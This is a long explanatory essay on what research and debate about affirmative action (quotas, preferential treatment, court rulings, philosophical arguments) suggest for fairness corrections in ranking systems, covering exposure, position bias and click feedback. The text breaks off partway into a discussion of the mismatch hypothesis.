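# What the evidence on affirmative action predicts for AI rankings that correct group disparities

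## How quotas, preferential treatment and ranked lists work

Affirmative action is any policy that goes beyond banning discrimination and takes active steps to raise a disadvantaged group's share of places, jobs, contracts or offices. India had caste quotas under colonial rule, and dozens of other countries have since adopted their own policies, so economists have had decades to measure who gained and who lost. Search engines, hiring platforms and language models now rank people and businesses. Without correction, these systems tend to reproduce their users' past choices and any disparities in their data. In a preference-correcting ranking, engineers have adjusted the order so that it does not simply repeat those patterns. How well the evidence on affirmative action predicts the effects of these corrections depends partly on how similarly the two work.

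### From outreach to quotas

Scholars disagree about which measures count as affirmative action and which are ordinary anti-discrimination law. Affirmative action policies are common. In *Affirmative action around the world*, Gisselquist, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of the 81 countries they coded had national laws favouring marginalised ethnic groups between 2000 and 2021. They mostly picked countries where they expected to find such laws, so this share does not estimate the worldwide rate.

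Affirmative action policies differ greatly in strength. *Does affirmative action address ethnic inequality?* (Schotte, Gisselquist and Leone, 2023), a review for the United Nations University's development economics institute (UNU-WIDER), uses a four-step scale. The scale comes from *Understanding attitudes toward affirmative action programs in employment* (Harrison, Kravitz and colleagues, 2006).

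Opportunity-enhancing measures are among the weakest forms of affirmative action. They widen or strengthen the pool of candidates before anyone selects from it. For example, Sakhnin College in Israel runs a preparatory programme meant to help Arab and Palestinian students get into higher education and do well there. The programme doesn't change how admission decisions are made.

Equal-opportunity measures put resources into stopping decision-makers from discriminating. In Northern Ireland, an article of law headed *Periodic reviews by employers* requires employers to examine who works in the firm and who leaves it, and decide whether Protestants and Catholics enjoy "fair participation". Legal-Island's *Fair employment monitoring* says that employers with more than ten employees must do this at least every three years, and mentions a recent £2,000 fine for breaches of the monitoring rules.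 An employer who finds a shortfall must work out what affirmative action would be reasonable, and set goals and timetables where practical. But the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Article 55 Review* says that employers need not match the population's proportions in every job. It lists two warning signs, which are unusually few applicants from one community or a regularly lower success rate among its applicants.

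A tiebreak lets group membership count only between equally qualified candidates. Section 159 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* allows this in hiring and promotion if the favoured candidate is "as qualified as" the other, the employer has no standing policy of favouring the group, and the step is proportionate. In an example from the government's notes to the Act, a police service with few ethnic minority officers may choose a minority candidate from several equally qualified candidates, provided it has also considered the merits of the others. An employer breaks the law by hiring a woman over a better-qualified man because the firm has few women.

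Strong preferential treatment, the strongest step, favours members of the group even when they are less qualified than other candidates. India's central government does this on a large scale. For posts filled by open national competition, it reserves 15% for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes, three official categories of disadvantaged communities, according to the Department of Personnel & Training's *Vacancies of Reserved Category* (2024). In the 2025 civil services examination, NDTV reported, the lowest successful mark was 963 in the general category, 931 for Other Backward Classes, 905 for Scheduled Castes and 902 for Scheduled Tribes. The gap between the general category and Scheduled Castes was wider in the smaller forest service exam, where UPSC's *Indian Forest Service Examination, 2025* lists cut-offs of 925 and 830.

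Harrison's top step combines two different devices, quotas and preferential treatment. A quota fixes a number or share of places for a group (India calls it a reservation), and the gap in marks then depends on the supply of candidates. Preferential treatment in the narrower sense adds weight to a group's applications, such as extra points in an exam, which makes the gap in marks predictable but leaves open how many places the group gets.

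### How a ranked list distributes attention

A quota divides up places that are often much alike, whereas positions in a ranked list differ in how much attention they get. People often look only at the top, and they click more on higher items even when lower ones are just as relevant. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022), a critical survey of the field, calls this position bias. A ranking therefore distributes exposure, which is the attention an item or person can expect given its position.

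To put numbers on exposure, researchers usually borrow a discount from a standard measure of search quality:

exposure at position *j* = 1 / log₂(1 + *j*)

The top position gets 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29. This curve is a convention. A platform can estimate its own by reordering items in experiments and tracking what people look at, and the result may be steeper or flatter.

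Suppose three of ten equally good candidates are women, and they rank 8th, 9th and 10th. Their exposure is 0.315 + 0.301 + 0.289 = 0.906. The total for the whole list is 4.544, so the women get about 20% of the exposure although they are 30% of the candidates. If they rank 2nd, 5th and 8th instead, their exposure rises to 0.631 + 0.387 + 0.315 = 1.333, or 29% of the total.

Everyone is still on the list, but the men together lose exactly the 0.43 that the women gain. The man at the top loses nothing, while the man who slips from second to third loses the most, about 0.13. Any correction of a ranking displaces somebody, much as a reserved university place does, but the loss is spread across several people in small amounts instead of falling on one rejected applicant.

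Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, used a similar case to show how a tiny difference between candidates can become a large difference in opportunity. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Relevance is the share of employers running the search who would find the candidate suitable. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three positions. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower, but they get about 45% less exposure by the formula above (the paper's text gives 30%, which does not match its formula). In a near-identical case, equalising the two groups' exposure reduced the list's usefulness to employers by less than half a percent on the standard measure.

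### Three rules and where they conflict

Exposure fairness is a rule that groups or individuals share exposure by a stated standard, and researchers have proposed several. Proportionality to numbers gives every group the same average exposure per member. Proportionality to relevance gives each group average exposure in proportion to its average relevance. An older and simpler kind of rule ignores exposure and sets a minimum share for a group in every top *k* (the top five, the top ten and so on). Engineers usually enforce a minimum share by re-ranking, or reordering a finished list until it meets the constraint, as LinkedIn did with its recruiter searches.

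With ten equally good candidates, the two proportional rules both give the women 30%. The minimum-share rule can still conflict with both. Suppose it requires at least 30% women in every top *k*, rounded down. That means at least one woman in the top four, two in the top seven and three in the top ten.

| Positions of the three women | Their share of exposure | Meets the minimum share in every top *k*? |
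|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 20% | No |
| 4, 7, 10 | 23% | Yes |
| 2, 5, 8 | 29% | Yes |
| 1, 9, 10 | 35% | No |
| 1, 4, 7 | 39% | Yes |

A platform can satisfy the minimum-share rule by placing the women at 4, 7 and 10, but they then receive well short of 30% of the attention. If it instead places one woman first and the other two last, the group gets more than its proportional share of attention, but the ranking breaks the rule at the top seven. Patro and colleagues point out that exposure rules allow a platform to make up a shortfall at one position with a gain at another, while top-*k* rules generally do not. Rounding also matters. If the platform rounds up instead of down, the women must stand at least as high as 1, 4 and 7, and their share of attention rises to 39%.

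The two proportional rules give different results when measured relevance differs between groups. If the men in the list of ten have a relevance of 0.8 and the women 0.6, proportionality to relevance gives the women 24% of the exposure, while proportionality to numbers still gives them 30%. Singh and Joachims give an extreme example in which three candidates score about 0.8 and the other three almost zero. Proportionality to numbers produces the same mixed list as before, in which roughly every second candidate is unsuitable. Proportionality to relevance would give the weak group about 2% of the exposure, but no ranking can achieve this, because even the bottom three of the six positions carry 36%.

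There may be no single order that hits a target exactly, so Singh and Joachims use a lottery over orders. In the list of ten, showing the women at 2, 4 and 8 to two-thirds of visitors and at 2, 5 and 8 to the rest brings the women's expected share of exposure to almost exactly 30%. Their method finds the most useful lottery that satisfies the platform's chosen rule, but it doesn't help the platform choose that rule.

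All of these rules also face the objection in *Equity vs. Equality* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2026) that equal exposure need not mean equal benefit. A new brand may mainly want people to see it, for example, while an established one wants sales. For job seekers the worry is more basic, since an employer can look at a woman's profile and pass over it.

### How a ranking learns its users' preferences

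Platforms rarely know how good a candidate is, so they estimate relevance from users' past behavior, mostly clicks and sometimes purchases or hires. In the simple model that Singh and Joachims use, the chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at the candidate multiplied by the candidate's relevance. Clicks therefore reflect both the old ranking and users' preferences, and both can affect the next ranking.

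In the old ranking, two candidates who each suit exactly half of all employers stand at positions 1 and 10. The first gets clicks from 50% of searches and the second from about 14%. A system that treats raw clicks as a measure of quality will rate the first more than three times as highly and keep the order unchanged. Engineers can correct this part of the problem by dividing each candidate's clicks by the candidate's exposure, which gives one half for both.

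Adjusting for position does not remove bias in users' preferences. Suppose one employer in ten never clicks on a woman. The women's relevance, correctly estimated, is now 0.45 against the men's 0.50, and the gap remains after the adjustment because it accurately reflects what users did. A ranking sorted by relevance then puts all three women below all seven men, and the women's share of exposure falls from the proportional 30% to 20%. They lose a third of their exposure, even to the nine in ten employers who are not biased. If the system also counts raw clicks, the women's click rate in the next round of training data will be nearly 50% lower than the men's, although the preference gap was only 10%.

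That arithmetic is deliberately simple. Patro and colleagues describe the general process as a first-exposed advantage, in which early clicks and sales raise an item's estimated relevance and therefore its future rank. They add that people tend to choose what others have already chosen. They base this on reasoning about how rankings work and do not measure the effect. They also warned in 2022 that nobody had yet shown in practice that continually rebalancing exposure overcomes the problem.

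Singh and Joachims concede in a footnote that the men's small advantage in their example might come from 3% of employers being biased. Sharing exposure in proportion to relevance would greatly reduce the effect of that bias, but it would still count the resulting advantage as merit.

### How researchers isolate an effect

If a group's share of jobs rises after a quota begins, it might have risen anyway. Most of the reliable evidence comes from a few methods of estimating what would have happened without the quota.

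A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a state bans preferential treatment in university admissions, and the graduation rate of its minority students falls from 60% to 57%, while in states that kept their policies it rises from 60% to 62%. The estimated effect of the ban is minus five percentage points, which is the three-point fall plus the two-point rise the state would have seen if it had followed the others. The estimate depends on the assumption that it would have followed them. If the state also cut its university budgets that year, the five points include the effect of that cut. The estimate can also be wrong if the ban affects the comparison group. A researcher who compares minority applicants with white applicants in the same state counts each lost place twice, because white applicants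 gain the places that minority applicants lose.

An event study tracks an outcome in each state or firm year by year before and after a policy starts or stops there, counting the year of the change as year zero. If outcomes in affected and unaffected places were already diverging, that should be visible in the years before zero. The later years show whether an effect grows, holds or fades, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show. The method is less reliable when people act before the policy changes, for example when employers start recruiting differently once a law looks likely to pass. Noisy data can also hide an earlier divergence. Estimates for ten or fifteen years after the change tend to rest on the few places that adopted the policy first, which may be unusual.

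Randomly assigned quotas avoid most of this. India reserves at least a third of village council headships for women, and several states have chosen the villages by lottery or by a rotation that works much like one. Since chance decided which villages had to elect a woman, comparing reserved and unreserved villages gives the effect of reserving a headship. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the whole system, because the quota may also change unreserved villages by encouraging women everywhere to stand. The results may also depend on the particular powers and terms of office of village councils, so they may not apply to engineering colleges.

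Such lotteries are rare. Among the studies of ethnic programmes in their review, Schotte and colleagues found only one experiment, which was conducted in a laboratory with Australian students. Ranking platforms can randomise more easily, because they can show different orders to randomly chosen users. But displacement can still bias the comparison, because a woman hired from the corrected list is no longer available to employers who see the uncorrected one.

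### What 194 studies add up to

The UNU-WIDER review by Schotte and colleagues is the widest survey of results. They started from 4,389 publications and kept 194, all in English and nearly all with their own quantitative analysis of an ethnic affirmative action policy in education, employment, business or elections. They judged 123 (63.4%) to report mostly positive effects and 17 (just under 9%) mostly negative ones. The others found mixed effects or none.

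The findings depend on which question the researchers asked. The review separates effects on the outcome a policy targets, such as enrolment, from later effects on the same people, such as their grades, graduation and earnings, and from effects on everyone else.

| Effect studied | Studies | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly targeted outcome | 161 | 69% | 6% |
| Later outcomes for the target group | 104 | 55% | 19% |
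| Other disadvantaged groups | 25 | 28% | 44% |
| Groups that were not disadvantaged | 37 | 8% | 73% |

The result in the top row is close to true by construction, because a law that reserves places for a group will raise the group's share of those places if anyone enforces it. The reviewers themselves say that this row drives the headline figure of 63%. So when UNU-WIDER offered that figure to general readers as an answer to whether the policies are successful, "successful" mostly meant that representation went up. The row on later outcomes is relevant to more contested claims, including the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that preferential treatment harms its beneficiaries by placing them where they are less prepared than their peers. The bottom row mostly shows displacement, which is hard to avoid when the number of places is fixed. Schotte and colleagues judge that these losses are often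 moderate.

A count like this shows where researchers have looked, and that they rarely found a policy that lowered the representation it was meant to raise. It doesn't show how large the effects were, because a study that found a one-point rise in enrolment counts as much as one that found a doubling. It also can't be used to weigh gains against losses.

It also counts a policy many times if many studies examine it. Of the 181 studies of single countries, more than 70% concern the United States, India, Brazil or Malaysia. Schotte and colleagues show the problem with an example of four imaginary countries. The policy works in one and backfires in the other three, but the first supplies three-quarters of the studies, so a reader of the literature would conclude that the policy usually works. When they reweighted the real studies to offset the concentration in a few countries, the share of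 positive results for directly targeted outcomes fell from 69% to 57%, and the share of negative results more than doubled, to 13%.

The studies also vary in quality. Of the 194, 95 are purely descriptive and only 31 use difference-in-differences or a comparable design. Those 31 are the most favourable group, and 27 of them reach positive verdicts. Weaker methods may understate the benefits, or the pattern may reflect where good data exist, since 29 of the 31 examine the United States, India or Brazil.

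## The main views on correcting rankings by group

People disagree about what correcting a ranking is for, so counting studies can't settle whether a platform should do it. Some want the platform to correct for as long as one group trails another. Others would correct for a few years, to break a self-perpetuating pattern. Many people object to any use of group membership, and some of them would rather improve the information about candidates and widen the pool. Philosophers and judges worked out most of the arguments in disputes over jobs and university places. Only a few authors have applied them to algorithms, so much of what the arguments imply for rankings is inference.

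### Correct for as long as the disparity lasts

The philosophical debate grew quickly after 1972, when the US government told universities and its other contractors to set goals and timetables for hiring women as well as minorities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001), two philosophers defended preferential treatment in 1973 on quite different grounds.

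Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring as a way to make amends to women and minorities, whom employers had shut out of the workplace. Her main case was using it to break ties between equally qualified candidates, though she thought the argument might apply more broadly.

Critics such as Robert Simon, George Sher and Alan Goldman answered that this kind of redress goes to the wrong people. The woman who gets a university post usually has a good education already, so she is probably among those whom discrimination hurt least, and the young man who loses the post probably had no part in the discrimination. Mary Anne Warren replied that the man has probably gained from sexism at some point and the woman has probably lost, so giving extra weight to women may make selection fairer overall. James Rachels argued similarly that some white applicants have better qualifications only because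 they never faced the obstacles their black competitors did. But Sher objected that giving every member of a group the same bonus is an imprecise way to offset individual disadvantages. A hiring platform would probably be even less precise, since it often knows little about a candidate beyond the profile.

Nagel (1973), in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*, argued that justice doesn't require preferential treatment, but that such treatment isn't seriously unjust either, because the system it departs from is already unjust. That system ties economic rewards to credentials that people have very unequal chances of earning. He concluded that an institution can set aside its usual criteria if it has a good enough reason.

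His argument fits rankings quite well, although he wasn't writing about them. In the six-person list that Singh and Joachims describe, the best man gets 2.3 times the exposure of the best woman for a tiny lead in relevance. The man can hardly claim to deserve that much more exposure, because the gap comes from how people read lists, and the platform decides who benefits from it.

Singh and Joachims therefore treat exposure as a scarce resource that the platform allocates, and argue that platforms have responsibilities to the people they rank as well as to those who search. They distinguish this from the older practice of diversifying results to make them more useful to searchers. A fairness rule gives rights to the people on the list, even if the results become somewhat less useful to searchers. They don't think any one rule is right everywhere. Their rules have no end date. The platform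 applies the rule to every search, but makes no correction if the uncorrected order already complies.

American universities have mostly defended affirmative action by saying that a diverse student body gives all students a better education, much as engineers defended diversified results as better for all users. Anderson (2002), in *Integration, Affirmative Action, and Strict Scrutiny*, argued that universities actually use affirmative action to integrate, and that neither diversity nor compensation explains this practice. She starts from the fact that black and white Americans largely live, study and work apart. In 1980, 68% of black residents in thirty large metropolitan areas would have had to move to spread the races evenly. In major metropolitan areas, 58% of white-owned firms had no minority employees, and even in black neighbourhoods a third had none.

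This separation keeps black Americans away from opportunities whether or not anyone intends it. Anderson also thinks it damages democracy, because leaders who come from one isolated part of society won't know how everyone else lives. Institutions may therefore use race to end the separation, even where nobody can trace it to an illegal act. The compensation argument can't justify this, since it covers only the damage that past wrongdoing caused.

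Her figures are decades old, and her argument weakens to the extent that segregation has fallen since. On her account, a correction should last as long as the segregation does and should change who works and studies together. By that standard, a ranking that brought minority candidates more attention but no more jobs would achieve nothing.

Taylor (2009), in *Rawlsian Affirmative Action*, found that John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity supports lasting corrections much less than it appears to. The principle looks like a third defence of them because Rawls held that "those with similar skills and talents should have similar life chances", so a persistent gap between equally talented groups suggests that something is wrong. Taylor adapted a scale from Nagel, similar to Harrison's, that runs from laws against discrimination, through outside monitoring and help with preparation,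 to bonus points and quotas.

Taylor argues that in a just society, Rawls's principles require the laws and occasionally allow the monitoring. In an unjust society, they also allow help with preparation, but almost never bonus points or quotas. His reason is that Rawls ranks open competition for positions above equal chances of succeeding in it. If Taylor is right, a Rawlsian would help women write better profiles but wouldn't re-rank the list.

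Rawls himself may have been more permissive. He published almost nothing on the subject, but according to his student Samuel Freeman, he said in lectures that preferential treatment might be a proper remedy for the present effects of past discrimination. Rawls assumed it would be temporary.

### Correct for a time, then stop

Several defenders of preferential treatment have made the same assumption. Goldman criticised Thomson but accepted some temporary measures. He thought that rational people designing a society would want each job to go to the most competent candidate. But he also thought that where opportunities are very unequal, following that rule can make the injustice worse, so institutions may break it for a while if doing so makes the rule fairer to apply later. Similarly, in 1978 Justice Harry Blackmun judged racial preferential treatment by how quickly it would bring about a society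 in which race doesn't matter.

These arguments require a temporary push to have a permanent effect, and economists have proposed a way this could happen. Suppose employers expect few women to have learned a skill, and therefore ignore women who say they have it. Women then gain less from learning the skill, so fewer learn it, which confirms the employers' expectation. The market could be just as stable if employers expected women to have the skill and women therefore learned it. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury built the best-known model of these self-fulfilling expectations. A temporary rule might move the market from the bad pattern to the good one, after which employers would have no reason to go back. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, note that Hu and Chen's 2018 research on algorithmic fairness proposed short-term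 interventions of this kind.

A ranking that learns from clicks can fall into a similar trap. A temporary correction could give candidates near the bottom a chance to build a record. Whether the gains would last depends on why employers passed them over. If employers didn't know these candidates, they should keep getting clicks after the correction ends. If some employers refuse to consider women, the gap will come back.

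In his Commentary essay *‘Affirmative Action’* (1989), the economist Thomas Sowell attacked the promise that affirmative action programmes would be temporary. He compared countries with very different governments, cultures and favoured groups, and reported that programmes which officials had repeatedly called temporary tended "not only to persist but also to expand in scope". The expanding programmes took in more groups, spread to new areas of life for the same groups, or did both. In *The Global Debate Over Affirmative Action* (2004), a column reposted by Capitalism Magazine, he named Malaysia as a rare exception because its government had just announced that computers would admit university students on their academic records, regardless of ethnicity.

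The American record mostly fits Sowell's pattern. In 2003 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor upheld the University of Michigan Law School's use of race in admissions and expected that such measures would be unnecessary in 25 years. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), Chief Justice John Roberts called that expectation "oversold". Neither Harvard nor the University of North Carolina, the other defendant, thought the measures would be unnecessary by 2028. Some American programmes have ended, but voters, legislators and judges ended them. Nine states have banned race-conscious affirmative action, starting with California in 1996.

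A programme may continue because the disparity does, as supporters of lasting corrections would want, so its persistence doesn't show that it failed. But programmes' tendency to persist is a serious problem for anyone who defends a correction only because it will end. A platform could program its correction to end, for example by dropping a re-ranking rule once the uncorrected list has satisfied the rule for a year. Sowell's evidence suggests that managers would find reasons to keep the rule, or that other groups would ask for one too, but that evidence comes from governments and universities, not platforms.

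### Treat individuals alike whatever their group

Legal scholars use two principles to describe the purpose of anti-discrimination law. Under the anti-classification principle, decision-makers should not consider attributes such as race and gender. Under the anti-subordination principle, they should dismantle the hierarchies that keep some groups in a lower position, even if that requires using those attributes.

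Lisa Newton gave an early philosophical defence of equal treatment in 1973. She argued that an employer who favours women and black applicants commits the same injustice as the old segregationists, because both violate the equality of citizens. Carl Cohen thought it wrong "always and everywhere" to advantage a group for a physical trait irrelevant to the benefit. He admitted that preferential treatment might serve "terribly important objectives", but still rejected it. Simon argued that each applicant has a right to equal consideration. These positions are attractive partly because they explain why the old discrimination was wrong without first adding up its effects. They also give the rejected applicant a claim of his own, whatever the gain to others.

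The 2023 ruling rests on several arguments, and not all of them are this absolute. American courts allow the government to classify people by race only if it serves a compelling interest and the classification is necessary to serve it. Since 1978 the main interest that universities could cite had been the educational benefit of diversity. In that year Justice Lewis Powell rejected a medical school's quota of 16 places in 100, and also rejected the school's wish to counter discrimination in society at large, but he accepted diversity as a goal. Roberts, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority, found five faults with how Harvard and North Carolina pursued it:

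- **The goals were too vague.** A judge can work out whether a worker has received enough back pay, but not whether a university has trained enough leaders.
- **The categories were crude.** "Asian" covered both South and East Asians, and North Carolina's lawyer didn't know how the university would classify someone from Jordan or Iran. A class with 15% of its students from Mexico would look better than one with 10% from several Latin American countries.
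- **Race counted against some applicants.** A lower court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. "College admissions are zero-sum", Roberts wrote, so a benefit for some applicants is a cost to others.
- **The universities stereotyped.** They assumed that students of one race bring something that others can't.
- **There was no end point.** Black students made up between 10.0% and 11.7% of those Harvard admitted in every class from 2009 to 2018, which Roberts took as a sign of racial balancing.

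Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it shows some personal quality or ability. A better programme might, in principle, resolve the complaints about vague goals, crude categories and the missing end point, but the complaints about burdens and stereotypes would be harder to resolve.

The point about burdens also applies to ranked lists, where giving one group more exposure means giving another less. Each person's loss may be tiny, but that matters little to someone who thinks each candidate has a right to equal consideration.

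In his concurring opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas objected to "any sorting mechanism that takes race into account in any way". He was writing about admissions, but his objection would also apply to a résumé screener. On this view, a screener that favours women is as unfair as one that favours men, such as the recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. Bent (2020) uses that tool as his example of unintended discrimination in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*.

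The Harvard ruling covers universities, so it doesn't directly govern a private hiring platform. A 1991 law that bars American employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests" by race or sex may matter more. Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written exam and a field test. If the written exam predicted success well for white candidates and the field test predicted it well for other candidates, the city couldn't weight the two differently by race, even though this would make its predictions more accurate. He thinks it is unclear whether machine-learning systems count as tests under the law.

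American judges have also treated explicit formulas more harshly than discretion. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the University of Michigan law school's individual review of applicants and, on the same day, struck down the university's undergraduate system, which gave minority applicants 20 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two systems had similar results, and that the law school's admissions director regularly checked the incoming class's racial make-up. A re-ranking rule looks much more like the point system than the individual review.

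Ronald Dworkin offered the most influential reply to the moral argument. He distinguished equal treatment, which voters are entitled to, from treatment as an equal, which requires a government to take each person's loss as seriously as anyone else's but allows a larger gain to the community to outweigh it. In his view, an applicant is wronged only if prejudice or contempt lies behind the loss. Justice William Brennan had similarly argued that the Constitution forbids laws that mark a group as inferior, and that a medical school's attempt to admit more minority students did not mark white applicants that way. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the Harvard case, wrote that the guarantee of racial equality allows race-conscious means in a society that has never been colourblind.

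Thomas replied that judges can't reliably tell good racial classifications from bad ones, and that the people they disadvantage may also belong to a group with a history of mistreatment. Asian Americans, for example, had faced immigration bans, segregated schools and, in the case of Japanese Americans, internment. He added that today's 17-year-olds, whatever their race, weren't responsible for segregation. This is a strong reply to the compensation argument but a weaker one to Anderson, whose argument doesn't depend on the person who loses a place being guilty of anything.

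In practice, a system that ignores group membership can still treat groups differently. Other data, such as an address or a hobby, can stand in for race or gender, which is why Bent calls colourblind algorithms "an exercise in futility". A ranking that learns from users' biased clicks can also put women lower without using gender.

Supporters of equal treatment could respond to this in two ways. They could say that the employers are at fault and the platform has done nothing wrong, or they could let the platform correct for the bias only enough that equally good candidates tie again. The second response seems closer to the moral idea behind equal treatment, but it would require the engineers to use gender, which breaks the literal rule.

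In *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, Keswani and Celis (2024) want engineers to adopt the anti-subordination principle instead. They argue that most fairness methods in machine learning follow anti-classification, and that such methods adjust one decision at a time, take little account of later effects, and can make a harmful application look respectable. Their definition of anti-classification is unusually broad, though, because it can include rules that equalise outcomes between groups when group membership should be irrelevant to the task. Thomas would reject many of those rules because enforcing them requires sorting people by group.

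### Improve the information and widen the pool

Some people who dislike group-based selection still want more equal results. *Thomas Sowell was Right As Usual* (RealClearPolicy, 2022) is by a longtime advocate of recruiting more widely and closing racial gaps in schools, who says decades of watching universities convinced him that Sowell was right about preferential treatment. *Teaching Affirmative Action* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2018) separates procedural affirmative action, which treats group identity as irrelevant to the decision, from preferential affirmative action, and calls only the second controversial.

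The case for better screening is strongest where poor information causes the disparity. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges a person by the average or the reliability of information about their group because individual information is poor. Suppose an employer predicts a candidate's ability like this:

prediction = *r* × test score + (1 − *r*) × group average

Here *r* is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. Two candidates both score 80, but the first comes from a group that averages 70 and the second from a group that averages 60. With a reliability of 0.5, the employer predicts 75 for the first and 70 for the second. With a reliability of 0.9, the predictions are 79 and 78. The better test raises the second candidate's prediction by 8 points without giving anyone extra weight.

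This helps individuals whom the employer had underrated. It doesn't change the groups' averages, so if those reflect real differences in preparation, the group with the lower average will still win fewer of the top places unless better schools narrow the gap. A platform can also improve its information by exploring, which means showing employers some unfamiliar kinds of candidates to learn how they do.

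Widening the applicant pool can change a group's share of those selected even when the ranking gives no weight to group. Suppose 90 men and 10 women of similar ability apply for a job, and the employer interviews ten people. On average, one will be a woman. If the platform finds another 30 women who are just as good, the average rises to about three. The men's expected number of interviews falls from nine to about seven, but most supporters of equal treatment would accept that loss because everyone competed under the same rules.

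The closest computational evidence comes from Zezulka and Genin, who used records of about 100,000 unemployed people in Switzerland to simulate an employment office that uses an algorithm to decide whom to send on training programmes. In the records, about 44% of the women and 40% of the men became long-term unemployed. Requiring the algorithm's risk predictions to satisfy common fairness rules made the simulated office worse at both reducing long-term unemployment and closing the gender gap. One of those rules, statistical parity, requires women and men to have the same distribution of risk scores. Women were at higher risk, so equalising the scores probably hid some of their need. Predicting how much each person would gain from each programme worked better.

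The lesson applies only partly to hiring. When an employment office gives its help to people with poor prospects, accurate predictions direct more of that help to the disadvantaged group. A hiring platform gives the best positions to people who already look strong, so accurate predictions could preserve the gap or widen it. The Swiss result also comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show what happens when an office uses such a system.

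Institutions can also select on income or place instead of race, as Texas does when it guarantees university places to top students from every high school. Thomas objected that universities using racial criteria gave a wealthy black applicant the same advantage as a poor one, which an income criterion would avoid. But Keswani and Celis cite simulations in which socioeconomic criteria raised minority representation less than racial criteria did. They also find it odd for a university to choose a race-neutral rule in the hope of changing the racial makeup of its students. A strict believer in equal treatment might object to that too, since the university still considers race when it picks the rule.

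### What evidence can and can't decide

City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, divides the dispute into a moral question, whether such discrimination is acceptable, and a practical one, how it affects people's lives. The division is useful because evidence about a correction's effects cannot refute the purest versions of two of these views.

Society should pay the compensation it owes someone even if the money doesn't help their career. Courts award damages even when the victim might spend them badly. Similarly, Cohen's objection would stand even if researchers proved that preferential treatment doubled black incomes without lowering quality, and proof that it harmed its beneficiaries wouldn't make his principle any truer.

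The argument for compensation does depend on other facts, such as who was wronged and whether those same people gain. If most of the extra exposure in a corrected ranking went to women who had never lost anything to discrimination, it would be poor compensation however well their careers went. The argument for equal treatment depends on different facts, because someone has to work out whether a ranking already treats people unequally, for example because of biased clicks, before deciding whether a correction introduces unfairness or removes it.

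The other arguments rely much more on consequences. Anderson's argument depends on segregation causing inequality and on affirmative action reducing it. Goldman would break the rule of competence only if doing so makes opportunities more equal. The case for a temporary correction fails if the market reverts once the correction ends, and the case for better information fails if information wasn't the problem. Sowell's case also rests on consequences. The Hoover Institution, where he was a fellow, presented his 2004 book as moving the discussion beyond principles to what affirmative action policies have done.

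Most people argue from both principle and consequences. Thomas says that the Constitution forbids racial classification whatever its benefits, but he also argues at length that it does harm. He endorses the mismatch hypothesis, and adds that successful black and Hispanic people carry a stigma because others wonder how they got their positions, and that rejected applicants grow resentful. Sotomayor rejects the mismatch hypothesis and cites her own evidence. If either justice were wrong about mismatch, that wouldn't affect the legal principle they defend, but they would lose an argument that persuades many people who don't share the principle.

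The universities' defence of diversity shows the same mixture. They and their allies told the Court that racial diversity improves students' thinking and prepares them for work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether Michigan or Texas would really have dropped affirmative action if studies had found no such benefit. That seems unlikely, because their programmes followed race much more closely than other kinds of diversity. This suggests that integration was the real aim and that the educational benefits were the argument the law allowed. A company that says it corrects a ranking to improve quality could similarly be asked whether it would keep the correction if quality fell.

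### The factual questions that divide the views

Seven factual questions matter to almost everyone who doesn't rest their whole case on principle.

| Question | Answer that favours a correction | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people moved up benefit? | They get better jobs or degrees and keep them | They fall behind better-prepared peers |
| What does it cost in quality? | Little, because the candidates are close or the old ranking underrated some of them | Employers and users get clearly worse matches |
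| Do the gains last after it stops? | Employers have learned something and keep choosing these candidates | The old gap returns |
| Does exposure turn into outcomes? | Employers hire people they would otherwise have missed | Employers see them and still pass them over |
| Do people game it? | Group membership is hard to fake and firms comply in substance | People misstate their group and firms comply on paper |
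| Is there a backlash? | Those who lose a little exposure barely notice or accept it | Resentment and stigma cancel some of the gains |
| What happens at scale? | Small corrections across many employers add up | One mistaken correction reaches every employer that uses the system |

Some findings would strengthen one view and weaken another. If a gap returns as soon as a platform stops correcting, the argument for a temporary correction fails, but those who favour lasting corrections have another reason to continue. If employers ignore the candidates a platform moves up, Anderson would have to call the correction a failure, though someone who cares about a fair share of attention might still be satisfied. If correction reduced quality very little, almost every defender would welcome the result, but it would not change Cohen's position.

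## Do the people moved up gain in the long run?

Suppose a selective university admits a student only because it gives extra weight to her group, and she would otherwise have gone to a less selective one. According to the mismatch hypothesis, she would have been better off at the less selective university, because she is less prepared than her classmates at the selective one and may struggle to keep up. On this view, she would have been more likely to finish her degree at the less selective university, especially in a science, and might have earned more later.

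Testing for mismatch would require comparing how a student did with how the same student would have done elsewhere, and nobody can observe both. Students who benefit from preferential treatment usually get lower marks than their classmates, because they were less prepared when they arrived. People often mistake this gap for evidence of mismatch.

The economists Peter Arcidiacono, Esteban Aucejo, Patrick Coate and Joseph Hotz stated the condition precisely in 2014. They gave each campus its own formula for a student's chance of graduating:

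chance of graduating = *a* + *b* × preparation

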